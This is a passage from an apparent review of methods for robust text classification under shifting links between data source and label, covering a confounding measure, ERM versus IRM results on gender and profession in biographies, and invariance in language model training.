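Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, did include all three, among nineteen methods for text classification. They study what happens when the link between a text's source and its label changes. For example, one hospital may contribute clinical notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, while another contributes a random sample. With $Y=1$ for a note that mentions drug abuse and $Z$ for the hospital, they measure the link as

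$$\log\alpha=\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}$$

If 60% of the first hospital's notes and 15% of the second's mention drug abuse, the log of the ratio of these shares is ln 4 = 1.39. If the first hospital later stops selecting its notes and its share also drops to 15%, the log ratio is 0. A classifier that has learned to recognize the first hospital's abbreviations will then predict drug abuse too often.

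Tan and colleagues show that if a classifier is unaffected by the source, its predictions must be independent of the source within each class. This is close to CDANN's aim. In their experiments, ERM failed when the link between source and label changed, and removing that link from the training data remained a strong baseline. A developer who knows the sources can remove it by resampling.

IRM has done better on language models when researchers designed the domains for it, as Grunenwald and colleagues did when they tested it on gender and profession in biographies. ERM relied on gender most when the two professions it had to tell apart were similar. When the correlation between gender and profession was reversed, average accuracy for the five most similar pairs was 28.3% with ERM and 72.3% with IRM. For the five least similar pairs, it was 58.4% with ERM and 85.3% with IRM.

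The same paper describes a 2022 study by Peyrard and colleagues, who built the idea of invariance into the language model's own training. The benefits were clearer when they removed a known bias in a controlled experiment than when they trained on broad, mixed collections of text.
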